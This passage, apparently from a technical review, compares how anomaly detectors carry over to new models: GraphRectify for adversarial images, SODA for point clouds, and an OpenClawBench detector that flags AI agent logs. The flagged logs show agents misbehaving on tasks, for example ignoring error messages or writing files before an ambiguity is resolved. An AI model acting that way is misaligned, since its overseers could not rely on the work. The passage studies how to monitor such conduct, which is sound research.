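Here v_new and v_old are the lists that the new and old classifiers produce for the same image, and R is a small trained network. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no number changes by more than 0.1. Training R requires labelled images and attacks on the new classifier. The old classifier must also keep running after the move, which roughly doubles the computation if the two are similar in size.

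The table gives AUROCs averaged over three datasets, three changes of classifier, four kinds of attack and five amounts of training data.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Old detector without adaptation | 0.299 |
| Adapted, without the old classifier's features | 0.819 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| Full GraphRectify | 0.877 |

Reversing the scores probably wouldn't fix the 0.299. The attacks in this test are designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier, so they push the detector's output towards "clean". A detector with no useful signal would then end up below 0.5, and if its scores were reversed, the attacker would push them the other way.

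The second row shows that the reused graph network does worse than a new detector without the old classifier's features, which suggests that the old detector doesn't explain the method's success. Full GraphRectify uses features from two classifiers, while the detector trained from scratch uses features from one. An attack designed for one network may affect another differently, and that difference could be a useful signal. Training a new detector on both classifiers' features would show how much the reuse contributes, but the paper doesn't include this test.

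With only 1% of the training data, GraphRectify had a lower AUROC than training from scratch (0.764 against 0.789). The gap was largest on STL-10, where 1% is about 90 images and the AUROCs were 0.564 and 0.727. The method did best on SVHN and in the move from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, where it scored 0.850 against 0.781. All the classifiers were convolutional networks.

The same idea would be hard to apply to ordinary outliers, because nobody has examples of them to train on. Suppose an old detector flags images with a large value of one feature, and this feature is always close to zero on reference images. We then fit a map from the new network's features to the old ones, using only reference images. A map that returns zero for this feature on *every* image would fit the reference data almost perfectly, but the detector would then flag nothing.

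### Adjusting scores with the unlabelled test batch

*SODA* (Goodge, Xu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the network unchanged and corrects the scores after computing them. It works with point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. Its backbone, ULIP-2, places point clouds and text in a shared feature space, but was trained on computer-designed objects. Its classification accuracy fell from 94% to 74% on scans of real objects. Scans of real chairs were farther from the word "chair" in feature space, but still close to each other.

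SODA uses this remaining structure. Each object starts with a score equal to its highest similarity to any reference class name, so here a higher score means more normal. The method then links the most similar 2% of all pairs in the test batch and repeatedly averages over the links:

new score = 0.2 × initial score + 0.8 × average current score of linked objects.

If a real chair starts at 0.2 and its neighbours average 0.6, its score after one round is 0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52. The experiments use five rounds. The full version also multiplies each object's score by its similarity to computer-designed examples of the reference classes.

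Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.865 with class names alone, and from 0.867 to 0.905 in the full version. It also improved other detectors' scores, including the largest softmax probability (0.788 to 0.832). It needs no training, and each round takes about a millisecond, compared with 34 seconds to extract the features.

Averaging can't add a signal that the neighbours lack. When Goodge and colleagues randomly moved the points of each object, the class-name version stayed at chance (AUROC 0.492 before averaging and 0.486 after), and the full version reached only 0.605. With a weaker backbone, PointCLIPv2, averaging raised the AUROC only from 0.637 to 0.653.

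An object's score also depends on what else is in the batch. If an unknown object's nearest neighbours were all chairs, its score would rise to 0.52, as the chair's did. In the main experiments, ten of the fifteen classes were outliers, so most unknown objects had others of their own kind nearby. Performance could be considerably worse where outliers are rare, and a system that judges one input at a time has no batch to use.

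### A detector that carried over without refitting

One detector needed no adjustment. For *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about 31,000 logs of AI agents using software tools. The agents ran on six different language models. They trained the detector to find logs in which the agent behaved badly while working on a task, for instance by ignoring an error message or by writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity. An agent can do this and still complete its task. The detector is a language model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and reads the log as text.

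When trained on logs from five of the models, the detector scored an F1 of 0.767 on 455 logs from the sixth, gpt-oss-20B. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged logs that are anomalous) and recall (the share of anomalous logs that the detector flags). The detector scored 0.793 when the training data included logs from gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5.4, which had no training on these labels, scored 0.483.

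The published rates imply that the detector caught 56 of the 73 anomalous logs and raised 17 false alarms. Three more correct detections would almost close the gap to the F1 of 0.793, so leaving the sixth model out of training did little harm. With all six models in training, F1 ranged from 0.633 on DeepSeek-R1's logs to 0.810 on a Qwen model's. F1 therefore seems to depend more on which model produced the logs than on whether the detector trained on that model's logs.

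This differs from moving an image detector and is probably easier. The detector's own network stays the same, and only the model that produces its input changes. All six models write in ordinary language, and the team converted the models' logs to one format with standardised tool descriptions, so there are no incompatible features to align. The tasks also come from the same benchmark.

Supervision is an even bigger difference between this detector and an out-of-distribution detector. This one learned from labelled examples of five kinds of anomaly, and the sixth model's logs contained the same five kinds. An out-of-distribution detector has to flag inputs that nobody has described in advance. A closer test would be to leave one kind of anomaly out of training and see whether the detector still flags it.

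The labels may also make transfer look easier than it is. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled the logs of all six agents, so a detector that learned its labelling patterns would score higher on the sixth model too. The labels matched human judgement on 280 of 300 logs, but calling every log normal would have matched on 275. The transfer result comes from a single training run with one model left out.

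### What each method assumes about the new data

The methods that need the least data tend to rely most on the new setting resembling an old one.

| Method | Data needed from the new setting | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| UFCOD | About 100 unlabelled reference images | The images are valid and typical, and outliers differ from them in f₁ or f₂ |
| SABRE | 50 to 150 labelled images, including outliers | Later outliers resemble those in the sample |
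| Collapse-based rule | The classifier and its training data | Feature geometry favours the same detectors as in earlier networks |
| M3OOD | Reference data and an unlabelled test set | The task resembles one in the benchmark collection |
| GraphRectify | Labelled images and attacks on the new classifier | Later attacks resemble the training attacks |
| SODA | Class names and an unlabelled test batch | Objects still cluster by class, and outliers stay out of the known clusters |
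| OpenClawBench detector | None | The log format, tasks and kinds of anomaly stay the same |

Users can check some of these assumptions before relying on a method. They can look through UFCOD's 100 images for mistakes and use a few labelled objects to test whether SODA's known classes still cluster. The assumptions about outliers are harder to check. SABRE's sample can show that a detector fails on three tissue types, but a detector given zero weight for that reason might be the only one that can detect a fourth.
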